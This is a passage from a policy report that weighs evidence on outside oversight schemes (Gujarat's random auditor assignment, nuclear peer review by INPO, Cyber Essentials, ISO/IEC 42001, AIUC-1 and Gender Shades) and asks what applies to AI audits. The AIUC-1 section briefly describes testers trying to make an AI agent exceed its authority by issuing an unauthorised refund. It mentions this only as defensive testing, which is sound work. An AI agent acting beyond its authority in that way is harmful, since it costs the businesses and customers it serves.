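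This suggests that taking the choice of auditor away from the client can help even without new fees or repeat checks. But the Italian reform also ended the reappointment of auditors for a second term and brought in many new auditors, about 60 per cent of the pool. Italian auditors advise on the budget as well as check it, so some of the improvement may have come from different advice. The study also measured the municipalities' finances, not whether the auditors' reports were true. According to a newer summary of the study, the effects were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor, and they increased with auditors' expertise. A scheme that replaced expert auditors with independent but less skilled ones could therefore lose some of the benefit of independence.

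*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion trial in which Gujarat's regulator doubled its own inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they suspected of being dirtiest, and the paper's simulations suggest that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random assignment helps when it breaks the tie between an auditor and a client, but choosing inspection targets at random ignores what inspectors already know about the plants.

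### Later reforms in India

In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state, using software that leaves neither auditors nor officials any choice. Plants now pay a fixed fee. J-PAL says the regulator adopted the tested reforms, but its description of the new scheme mentions neither repeat checks nor pay for accuracy, and it gives no data on whether false reports fell across the state. If the parts of the original package depend on each other, the state-wide version may not work as well.

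3ie, which helped to fund the trial, says the trial influenced policy partly because courts already monitored the regulation of industrial pollution and because factories and auditors broadly agreed that the audits were not working. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random but leave their fees to later guidelines. Under these rules, if an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report prevails.

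### What carries over to AI audits

The finding about incentives probably applies best to AI auditing. The same audit firms reported differently depending on who chose, paid and checked them, and an AI auditor who needs a developer's next contract is under similar pressure. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) therefore favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or a central fund pay them, although *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that public appointment may cause delays and leave private auditors with less access. The trial does not show that AI auditors misreport as often as those in Gujarat, where the usual fee did not cover the cost of the work.

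The effect on pollution is harder to apply to voluntary standards because the Gujarat audits were compulsory. Even so, roughly 30 per cent of plants in each group filed no report in a given year, and the researchers found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. An AI developer could legally refuse to join a voluntary scheme that assigned its auditor, and the developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse. Those that joined would need a reason to act on a bad report. In Gujarat that reason was the threat of closure, and plants with little to fear from the regulator hardly changed.

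Pollution is also unusually easy to measure twice. In an AI audit, a second team could repeat tests for dangerous abilities if the developer gave it the same version of the model and the same access. But much of an AI audit may consist of judgements, such as whether a company has assessed a risk adequately. Two honest auditors can disagree about those, so a disagreement would not show that either had reported falsely. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with the second team might also teach them to guess what it would say.

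The researchers in Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about forty audit firms. Frontier AI has too few developers for such a lottery, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the pool of technical experts as small. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as is likely with AI developers. An AI scheme could still choose at random which of an auditor's tests a second team repeats. Over several years this could show whether auditors report test results accurately, but with so few developers it would provide little evidence on whether accurate audits make developers behave more safely.

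## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: peer review where accidents are rare

Auditors in Gujarat could measure the pollution their scheme was meant to reduce, but nuclear meltdowns are so rare that a company can run a plant badly for decades without having one. In the United States, nuclear operators pay a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect every plant and grade it confidentially.

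The US nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own.

The operators had a strong common interest in watching each other. *Hostages of each other*, Rees's 1994 study based on well over a hundred interviews, describes an industry in which each company had kept to itself until the accident showed that one unsafe operator threatened them all. Reddy, writing about insurance for AI, notes that operators also share the cost of a major accident, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to contribute if another has one. The nuclear operators gave their institute several ways to put pressure on weak members,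 whereas Responsible Care had put little pressure on members that ignored its codes.

### How the institute inspects and grades a plant

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the 2010 BP oil spill, describes how the institute carried out inspections at the time. The institute inspected each of the 66 U.S. nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies for that inspection only, and took what they learned back to their own plants.

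The inspectors look at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watch control-room staff handle simulated emergencies. They do not use a checklist, because the institute does not want plants to aim at ticking boxes. This avoids the rigid rules that Wijen warns about, but makes the result depend heavily on the inspectors' judgement.

The institute grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which signals problems serious enough for a shutdown. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it to the others immediately. At a larger dinner, the institute congratulates only the plants that received a 1.

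The grades also affect insurance costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, covers plants against damage and interruptions and charges less for those with top grades. A company that left the institute would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. No company had tried this. Membership is voluntary in law, but a company that wants to run a reactor therefore has little choice.

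### Peach Bottom

The institute's dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much this pressure could achieve and how slowly it worked. A letter from the company to the federal regulator (Austin, 1988) encloses a chronology that the institute's president, Zack Pate, had sent to the company's board.

In December 1984 inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and warned the chief executive. A year later they gave it a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent inspectors back earlier than usual. By late 1986 the grade had improved only to 4. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In later interviews by the company, someone alleged that everyone in the control room had once been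 asleep at the same time.

According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the institute's concerns prompted the NRC's order. Pate's letter instead attributes the order to six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the operators more professional. They went to the NRC when the company's managers failed to act. Pate's account is more convincing because he was writing less than a year later and had no reason to play down his own institute's part.

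The institute had more influence once the plant was closed. In September 1987 it rated Peach Bottom 5 again. Pate then told the board that the company was blaming the operators for failures that began with senior management, and that its reorganisation had mostly moved the same people to new posts. He asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

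Peer inspectors had identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, which is good evidence that their inspections could find serious faults. But private warnings and bad grades were not enough to make the company fix it. The company changed its leadership only when it also needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant.

### What the performance figures measure

In 2010, Jim Ellis, a later president of the institute, gave the oil spill commission the nuclear industry's main evidence that it had improved. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports these figures for a typical reactor.

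| Indicator | 1980s | About 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns a year | 7 | 0 |
| Workers' routine radiation exposure | Six times the 2010 level | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

Ellis also said that significant operating events had become fewer and less severe, but he put no number on this.

The capacity factor is the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. It mainly measures productivity. A well-run plant breaks down less often, but a plant can also raise its capacity factor by refuelling faster, which may do nothing for safety. Radiation exposure measures harm to workers, but it has little to do with the chance of a meltdown.

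Unplanned shutdowns are a better proxy for that chance. Most begin with a "scram", in which control rods drop rapidly into the core to stop the reaction. A scram heavily strains equipment and gives the safety systems another opportunity to fail, so it can be a precursor event, meaning a failure that could have led to a catastrophe if other safeguards had also failed.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied unplanned shutdowns at 47 plants that were already running before the accident. They measured how long each of 5,349 periods of operation lasted before an unplanned shutdown, and adjusted for how recently the plant had refuelled and how long it had just been closed. A yearly count of shutdowns would have been misleading because many plants spent more time out of service after 1979, which left less time in which an unplanned shutdown could occur.

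| Period | Average risk of an unplanned shutdown (1976–79 = 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 100 | |
| 1980–85 | 80 | 73–87 |
| 1986–91 | 51 | 46–56 |

The estimated risk fell at all but three of the plants with data for both the first and last periods, and the fall was statistically significant at 27. The fall was greatest at plants that had started with the highest risk. Chance may explain some of that, since a plant with an unusually bad record in the 1970s would probably have done better later anyway, but it cannot explain why the average halved. The risk fell only slightly at Peach Bottom's two reactors, and neither change was statistically significant.

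### Whether the institute caused the improvement

By the end of 1980 every American company running or building a nuclear plant had joined the institute. This left no domestic non-members for comparison, so an evaluator has to ask how much of the improvement other causes could explain.

Regulation by the NRC is the most serious rival explanation. After the accident, the NRC required plants to improve training and redesign control rooms, inspected them more often and demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry's training staff grew eightfold, and the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 to 71 by 1988. Both the institute and the NRC had pushed for better training, and David and colleagues do not separate the two organizations' contributions.

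More of the fall in risk came after 1985 than before. Ellis told the oil spill commission that the institute introduced numerical grades after its first five years because some members were ignoring its findings, so the grades could have caused the larger fall. But in the late 1980s the NRC also began closing plants it considered unsafe, sometimes for years, so the timing doesn't establish the cause either.

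Two studies offer more direct evidence that the NRC's actions affected safety. The first, *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions*, covers 101 reactors between 1985 and 1998, a period when the NRC ordered every operator to estimate the probability of different accidents at its plants. It finds that reactors had 8 to 27 per cent fewer safety-related disruptions per month after operators submitted these assessments. All the operators belonged to the institute throughout, so membership alone cannot explain the change, although other improvements made at the same time might. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events. This correlation held up under many statistical controls, but the plants that faced long reviews may have differed in other ways.

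Operators also gained experience. The 1996 study adjusts for a plant's first year of operation, when faults are common, but not for what its staff learned afterwards. Experience is only partly a rival explanation, because the institute circulates lessons among plants. Without it, each company might have had to learn more from its own mistakes. In 1986, for example, Pate complained to Philadelphia Electric that its operators had mishandled control rods and had not been trained on similar events elsewhere.

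Market deregulation came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s, but it may explain some of what followed. From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on the open market. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the rest before and after the sales. The sold plants produced more electricity, and their safety records improved relative to the others, with fewer fires, malfunctions and serious enforcement actions. Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because an unexpected shutdown now cost them profits.

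That result is fragile. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman herself calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are rare. The studies show fairly well that selling the plants did not make them noticeably less safe. They cannot show how much the institute achieved, because it inspected the plants in both groups.

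Rees's interviews can show how peer pressure worked and whether managers took it seriously. Rees credits the institute with a major part in the industry's transformation, but managers who took part in a successful reform may overrate its effects, and they cannot know what the NRC would have achieved alone. The institute very probably improved safety, given the faults it found and the pressure it applied, but the available figures are not enough to estimate its share of the improvement.

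Changes to the NRC's regulations could provide new evidence. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations under a presidential order, and Newsroom America reports that in September 2026 the agency proposed to cut requirements it considers outdated. If unplanned shutdowns stayed rare under looser rules, that would strengthen the case that the institute and the owners' own incentives sustain safety. The evidence would still be weak, because the changes would affect the whole industry at once and some of the old rules may have done little for safety.

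### Candour and secrecy

The institute does not publish its grades or reports. It shares lessons with other plants through a private website, after removing the name of the plant they came from. The insurer can look at the grades but does not receive copies. The institute also meets with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

The argument for secrecy is that people are more open about their mistakes when their answers will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The institute's history gives this some support. It first sent each inspection report to the whole industry but later sent it only to the company concerned, and Ellis said that discussions became more candid as a result. He was defending his own organisation's policy, and nobody outside it can compare the two sets of reports, but the claim is believable because a plant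 manager who expects a public grade has good reason to hide faults from the inspectors.

Because the grades are confidential, nobody outside the institute can check whether they are right. In 2010, 80 to 90 per cent of plants had a 1 or a 2, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Plants may have become much safer, or inspectors may have become reluctant to fail their colleagues. A researcher with the institute's old grades could test whether plants with a 4 went on to have more unplanned shutdowns than plants with a 1, much as the colleges rechecked readings in Gujarat. The institute could allow this without exposing current discussions by releasing grades after ten or fifteen years.

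The Union of Concerned Scientists has also faulted some inspections as insufficiently rigorous and asked whether a body that the industry pays for can be impartial. The conflict of interest is weaker than it was in Gujarat, because a nuclear plant cannot choose a more lenient inspector. But the industry as a whole still has a conflict, because its chief executives dominate the institute's board. Greenpeace objects to the lack of public transparency and points out that the institute failed to avert a near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2002. One failure is little evidence of how many others the inspections prevented. The NRC did not avert the near miss either, so a plant can come close to disaster even while two separate bodies are inspecting it.

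Partial disclosure is also possible. According to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010), the oil spill commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling that might share its evaluations with insurers and government regulators. This would keep reports out of the press while giving them to organisations that can act on them, though the public would still have to trust those organisations.

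### What AI developers could copy

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses nuclear power and aviation as models for AI. It concludes that industry bodies have been key to improving safety in both fields, and that voluntary initiatives could help to govern frontier AI by drawing on developers' expertise and resources. It makes recommendations to AI industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and to national regulators. Its evidence includes case histories, expert assessments and incident statistics. In the nuclear case, such evidence is a good reason to try peer review, but it cannot separate the institute's effect from the NRC's.

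The NRC's role is also the weakest point in the comparison with AI. Philadelphia Electric could resist the institute for years, but it could not run Peach Bottom without the NRC's permission. Hausman likewise expects profit to encourage safety only where a strong regulator can close a dangerous plant. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, praised the institute as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. As a warning, his commission's report cites a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it fundamentally flawed. A peer-review scheme for AI, including the standards body now planned for frontier developers, would have the same weakness unless some authority could stop a developer that ignored a bad grade.

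AI developers also have more to lose than nuclear utilities did by letting competitors inspect them. When the institute began, most of its members were utilities with regulated prices, and they used a small number of known reactor designs, so a visiting engineer was unlikely to leave with a valuable commercial secret. The oil spill commission expected peer inspection to be harder in offshore drilling, where companies guard their technology and worry that cooperating on safety might break competition law. Both problems are probably worse in frontier AI, where a visiting expert might learn how a rival trains its next model. Permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor would reduce that risk, but developers would lose some of what they learn by lending staff to each other.

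The insurance link may be easier to copy. An insurer could charge a developer more after a poor safety review, and developers that had to share the cost of each other's accidents would have a reason to demand strict reviews. But the insurer would need to know which failures make a catastrophe more likely. Nuclear operators must report unplanned shutdowns to the NRC, and engineers understand fairly well how a shutdown could lead to something worse. If each AI developer can decide for itself what counts as a serious incident, its count may fall only because it narrowed the definition.

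## Certificates for security and AI management: Cyber Essentials, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Insurers can put pressure on companies, as they do in nuclear power, and they also record which customers suffer losses. The British government treats such records as proof that its computer security certificate, Cyber Essentials, works. AI developers have begun to get certificates too. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions for a user, such as issuing a refund. Both are only a few years old, whereas Cyber Essentials dates from 2014 and has an official evaluation.

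### What Cyber Essentials requires

Cyber Essentials grew out of an investigation of attacks on several large organisations. According to Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, the attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and one or more of five basic controls would have stopped them. Certified organisations must have all five: they must use firewalls, set up devices securely, limit who can use each account, block malicious software and install security updates. ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026) reports that the latest version requires organisations to install critical updates within 14 days and to use multi-factor authentication on any cloud service that offers it.

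For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, the organisation fills in an online questionnaire, its board approves the answers and a certification body reviews them. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same five controls but adds independent tests of a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. Applicants pay a fee and can choose among more than 340 certification bodies, many of which also advise them on how to pass. A lenient certifier could therefore attract business, as a lenient auditor could in Gujarat.

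Britain issued 61,430 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (2026). Three-quarters were at the basic level, and most of those were renewals. The scheme reaches very few of the country's roughly 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses. Low uptake limits what it can do for national security, but gives evaluators a large pool of uncertified organisations for comparison, which the nuclear industry lacked.

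### What the official evaluation found

The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) compares 606 current and former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Both groups answered a survey in late 2023, and Pye Tait then interviewed 33 of the holders.

Pye Tait considered surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later, but chose the comparison partly because it was quicker. The evaluation therefore has no measurements from before certification. Pye Tait gave the two groups a similar mix of sizes and home nations, but could not match them in detail on anything else.

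How organisations were recruited could also have biased the survey. Certificate holders mostly received the link through the scheme's operator or their certification bodies, and nobody knows how many ignored it. To reach uncertified organisations, Pye Tait telephoned 8,845 organisations and got 491 interviews. Some declined because they did not feel confident talking about cyber security, so those that took part were probably more confident than uncertified organisations in general.

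Among certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls had improved their protection, and 76 per cent had taken security measures beyond the five controls. But uncertified organisations reported similarly high understanding and confidence. Pye Tait attributes this to overconfidence among organisations that had never tested their security. That may be right, but certificate holders could be overconfident too, and the survey did not test anyone's computers.

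Certificate holders rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations without a certificate. Certification may have taught holders about the danger, or worried organisations may have been more likely to seek a certificate.

Pye Tait also asked holders how fully they would have put each control in place if they had never become certified. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10, which, taken literally, means that the scheme changed little. However, people may overestimate what they would have done unprompted, and some interviewees described specific changes. One large business said that the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 ageing computers that nobody would otherwise have been watching. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, already met about 90 per cent of the basic requirements, but the outside assessment for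 Cyber Essentials Plus found faults that the company could then fix.

Both kinds of evidence can be right, because an organisation that would have done nine-tenths of the work anyway could honestly give itself a 9, yet an attacker may need only the tenth it would have left undone. The interviews are good evidence that the scheme changed practice in some organisations, but they cannot show how common this was, particularly as Pye Tait chose its three case studies, including Marl, to showcase success.

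There is better evidence that the controls work. Pye Tait cites a 2019 study by Such and colleagues, *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, which examined 20 small and medium-sized businesses and found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of them. The five controls fully mitigated 69 per cent of these vulnerabilities and partly mitigated another 29 per cent. This supports the claim that adopting the controls makes systems safer, but it doesn't show how many organisations adopt them because of the certificate.

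### What insurance claims can show

The main evidence on harm comes from insurance claims, because Pye Tait did not try to count successful attacks, which any one organisation may suffer rarely and may not want to disclose. A British organisation with a turnover below £20 million can get free cyber insurance if it certifies its whole operation. Pye Tait reports an official figure for 2022 that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. Anne W gives a later figure of 92 per cent, from the provider of the free insurance.

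In an October 2024 speech, the UK's cyber security minister said the government could now prove the scheme's benefits, citing the 92 per cent figure. A 2026 government press release also presents the figure as "proving it works".

A claim is in some ways a better measure than a survey answer, because a company has to show its insurer that it suffered a loss. But the comparison covers organisations only after certification, and careful companies may be more likely to certify. Suppose careful companies have a 1 per cent chance of making a claim each year and careless ones 10 per cent, and the certificate changes neither chance. The numbers in this table are invented.

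| Group | Careful companies | Claims from them | Careless companies | Claims from them | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 certified | 900 | 9 | 100 | 10 | 19 |
| 1,000 uncertified | 200 | 2 | 800 | 80 | 82 |

The certified group makes 77 per cent fewer claims (1 − 19/82), although the certificate prevented none. If the real gap were 80 per cent, certified companies would have made about 16 claims instead of 19, so the certificate would have cut their claims by only about 14 per cent. If the gap were 92 per cent, they would have made between 6 and 7, a cut of about two-thirds.

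The result depends heavily on how different the groups were to begin with. If 60 per cent of certified companies and 40 per cent of uncertified ones were careful, selection alone would produce 46 claims in the certified group and 64 in the uncertified group, a gap of 28 per cent. Most of an 80 per cent gap would then be an effect of certification.

Careful companies may be more likely to get certified, but this alone can explain a large gap in claims only under demanding conditions. A gap of 80 per cent means that uncertified companies claim five times as often as certified ones. For carelessness to explain that, careless companies would have to claim at least five times as often as careful ones and make up at least five times as large a share of uncertified companies as of certified ones. For a gap of 92 per cent, both ratios would have to be at least 12.5. It's hard to believe that carelessness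 alone accounts for a gap that large.

But other differences could add to the gap. Certified companies receive the policy free, and some may forget they have it or claim on a larger policy instead. If the uncertified companies chose to buy the same cover, they may have been expecting trouble and would be more likely to remember to claim. The claims data are therefore fairly good evidence that certified companies suffer fewer insured losses, but a poor estimate of how many losses the certificate prevents.

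Insurance claims also leave out some of the harm. The free policy excludes money stolen electronically. IASME, which runs the scheme for the government, acknowledges on its *Cyber Liability Insurance* page that the policy's £25,000 limit may be inadequate for a serious incident. A government press release puts the average cost of a significant cyber incident at £195,000, nearly eight times that limit. A count of claims also gives a minor breach the same weight as one that ruins a company.

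A better study would compare organisations with similar histories of attack. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews many medium and large businesses and charities more than once. Of those that had suffered a harmful incident by their first interview, 57 per cent reported another at the second, while 16 per cent of those that had reported no incident then reported one. Organisations that had suffered harm were also more likely to improve their use of the five controls afterwards. Companies may therefore adopt good security because they are unusually exposed to attack, which would make a certificate look less effective than it is.

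Government contracts might provide a suitable comparison. In Pye Tait's survey, 35 per cent of holders said they first sought certification mainly because a government contract required it. These companies were not necessarily especially careful beforehand. An evaluator could compare their insurance claims before and after the requirement with those of similar government suppliers whose contracts did not include it. The insurer would have to supply the number of policies and claims in each group, and each company's size and industry.

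### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of a process

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to identify and handle the risks of its AI. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. Two developers can therefore conform while using different safeguards and accepting different levels of risk.

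Accredited audit firms issue the certificates. Oracle, for example, got its certificate from Schellman, which a US accreditation board has approved for this work. CEPA, a policy institute, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders, so several frontier developers have adopted the standard.

The certificates differ in scope. Anthropic (2025) describes its certificate as covering its AI management system. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft names Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* reports that OpenAI's covers its consumer and business products and models. Anyone relying on a certificate has to check its scope, because a certificate for a public chatbot does not by itself show that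 the company applies the same procedures to unreleased models.

CEPA points out that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. An auditor checking a developer's process might ask whether the developer assessed the risk of misuse, put someone in charge of that risk and followed its own procedure. A tester checking the model itself would try to misuse it and record how often the attempts succeeded. A developer that documented the risk and decided to accept it could pass the audit even if its model failed the test.

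Pye Tait's survey included 53 organisations certified to ISO/IEC 27001, which covers the management of information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, and some organisations may have had good reasons to use other protections, but a certified management system evidently did not ensure that all five basic controls were in place.

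This result doesn't prove symbolic adoption, because an organisation can run a management system seriously and still choose different controls. To tell the difference, an evaluator needs evidence of what happens between audits. If a developer's staff complete most of their risk reviews in the few weeks before an audit, they are probably doing them for the auditor. The system is affecting decisions if reviews take place before product launches and sometimes delay or change those launches.

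ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is easier to test because factories produce pollution that outsiders can measure. An evaluator can apply difference-in-differences to factories' emissions, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care, and then check whether factories that use the system every day improve more than those that only prepare for audits. If only the daily users improve, the average improvement across all certified factories will be smaller than what the standard can achieve, but larger than what a certificate guarantees. Christmann and Taylor's work in China suggests that evaluators should also record how closely customers monitor each firm.

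### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 combines a review of procedures with tests of the product. The start-up that created it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), announced $15 million in funding in July 2025 and planned to provide insurance, audits and certification together (Fortune, 2025). The standard has more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

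An outside auditor gathers evidence that the controls exist. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says this includes reviewing the code, settings and logs of the product in use. AIUC runs the technical tests itself. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, says certification requires adversarial testing every quarter and a review of controls every year.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, uses the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The auditor would look for settings that restrict the agent to approved payment tools and limit transaction size, and for records of each tool use. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The auditor can tell from the settings that the company built a safeguard, and from the test whether it withstands those particular attacks.

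AIUC also argues that testing the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and connections to other systems. This is a good argument for testing the finished product, but it means that a result can go out of date when the company changes any of these parts. In its submission, AIUC recommends reassessing an agent after such changes. A test every three months could miss a fault that appears the day after an update.

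Certificate holders include companies that sell agents to other businesses. The Cloud Security Alliance lists the automation company UiPath in its public registry. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, says that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories. That figure measures the amount of testing, but an evaluator would also need to know how many tests the agents failed, how serious the failures were and whether the company fixed them.

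AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance available to certified companies. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The company seeking certification also chooses its auditor and which of its agents to submit, so it could submit its safest one. The standard does not define "agent".

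AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified unsafe agents. The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* quotes AIUC's chief executive as saying that leading insurers rely on the certificate when offering cover. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC has less to lose from a lenient test, although the insurers could stop accepting its certificates. Insurance also gives AIUC a reason to look for insured losses, which may not include all the harm an agent does to people other than its owner and customers.

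### How to test the effect of the AI certificates

An evaluator trying to find out whether ISO/IEC 42001 changed a developer's practices would probably learn most from the list of shortcomings the developer draws up before its first audit. If the list is nearly empty, the developer was already doing what the standard requires. If it is long, the evaluator can use dated records to check whether staff fixed each problem and whether the fixes lasted after the auditor left. The records must start before the developer decided to apply, because it may make most of its changes while preparing for the audit.

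This is a form of process tracing, so it suits frontier developers, but it would not show whether a new law or a large customer would have forced the same changes anyway.

More companies sell agents than train frontier models, so comparing certified and uncertified companies is more practical for AIUC-1. An independent tester could run the same attacks on both groups' agents before any company began preparing for certification and again a year later. Some attacks should stay secret so that companies cannot simply train their agents to resist the published ones. The tester would also have to keep part of the test unchanged because, according to Sensiba, the standard changes every quarter.

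To measure incidents as well, the study would need to define them the same way for both groups. AIUC's submission proposes recording the source of each failure, its consequences, how long it took to detect and which control limited the loss. The proposal also covers near misses, which are more common than serious losses and can show whether a required control prevented one. The study should divide incidents by the number of tasks the agents performed, since a heavily used agent will have more failures. Certified companies may also keep better logs, so the evaluator should separately count incidents that customers or insurers discover.

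AIUC could remove the selection effect by offering early certification to a random half of the companies on a waiting list and comparing the two halves before certifying the rest. But serious incidents may be too rare for such a trial to detect an effect. If 2 per cent of uncertified companies had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If the trial instead measured failure on a severe test, and certification cut the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent, about 200 companies in each group would be enough.

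## Public scoring of AI developers: Gender Shades, the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index

An outside body can score a developer without its consent, whereas a developer with something to hide can avoid certification by not applying. The scorer chooses the criteria, applies them to whatever it can test or read, and publishes the results with the companies' names. As with certificates, any penalty beyond bad publicity has to come from others, such as customers, investors, employees or lawmakers.

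Gender Shades, an early public scoring scheme, tested AI products directly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index mostly score what today's large developers publish about themselves.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three programs that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold to software developers for guessing from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The highest error rate for any program was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

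In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. For comparison, the follow-up also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

The table shows each program's error rate across all faces, and the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

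| Company | Error, 2017 | Error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (named) | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM (named) | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos (not named) | unknown | 6.6 | unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | unknown | 8.7 | unknown | 31.4 |

Error rates at the named companies fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women. For lighter-skinned men they fell by at most 0.3 points, because they were already close to zero.

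This is unusually direct evidence that an audit had an effect. Raji and Buolamwini tested the products themselves before and after publication, whereas most evaluations of AI standards rely on documents alone. Errors fell most where the audit had found problems. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which they had little reason to do if they had already planned the work. Still, IBM released its new version so soon that some of the work may have begun before it received the results.

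The comparison with Amazon and Kairos provides limited evidence of the audit's effect. Nobody had measured their programs in 2017, so a difference-in-differences estimate is not possible. Their error rates in 2018 were about the same as the named companies' a year earlier, as one would expect if companies improve only when named. But if Amazon's program had misjudged 16 per cent of faces in 2017, it would have improved about as much as IBM's did. The audit may also have influenced Kairos, which Raji and Buolamwini chose because it had responded publicly to the first study.

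Three companies are too few to show how developers in general respond to bad publicity, and these three had a fairly easy problem. Anyone could express the fault as a percentage, and the companies could reduce it largely by training on more varied photographs, which also made their products more accurate overall. Safety and profit therefore did not conflict.

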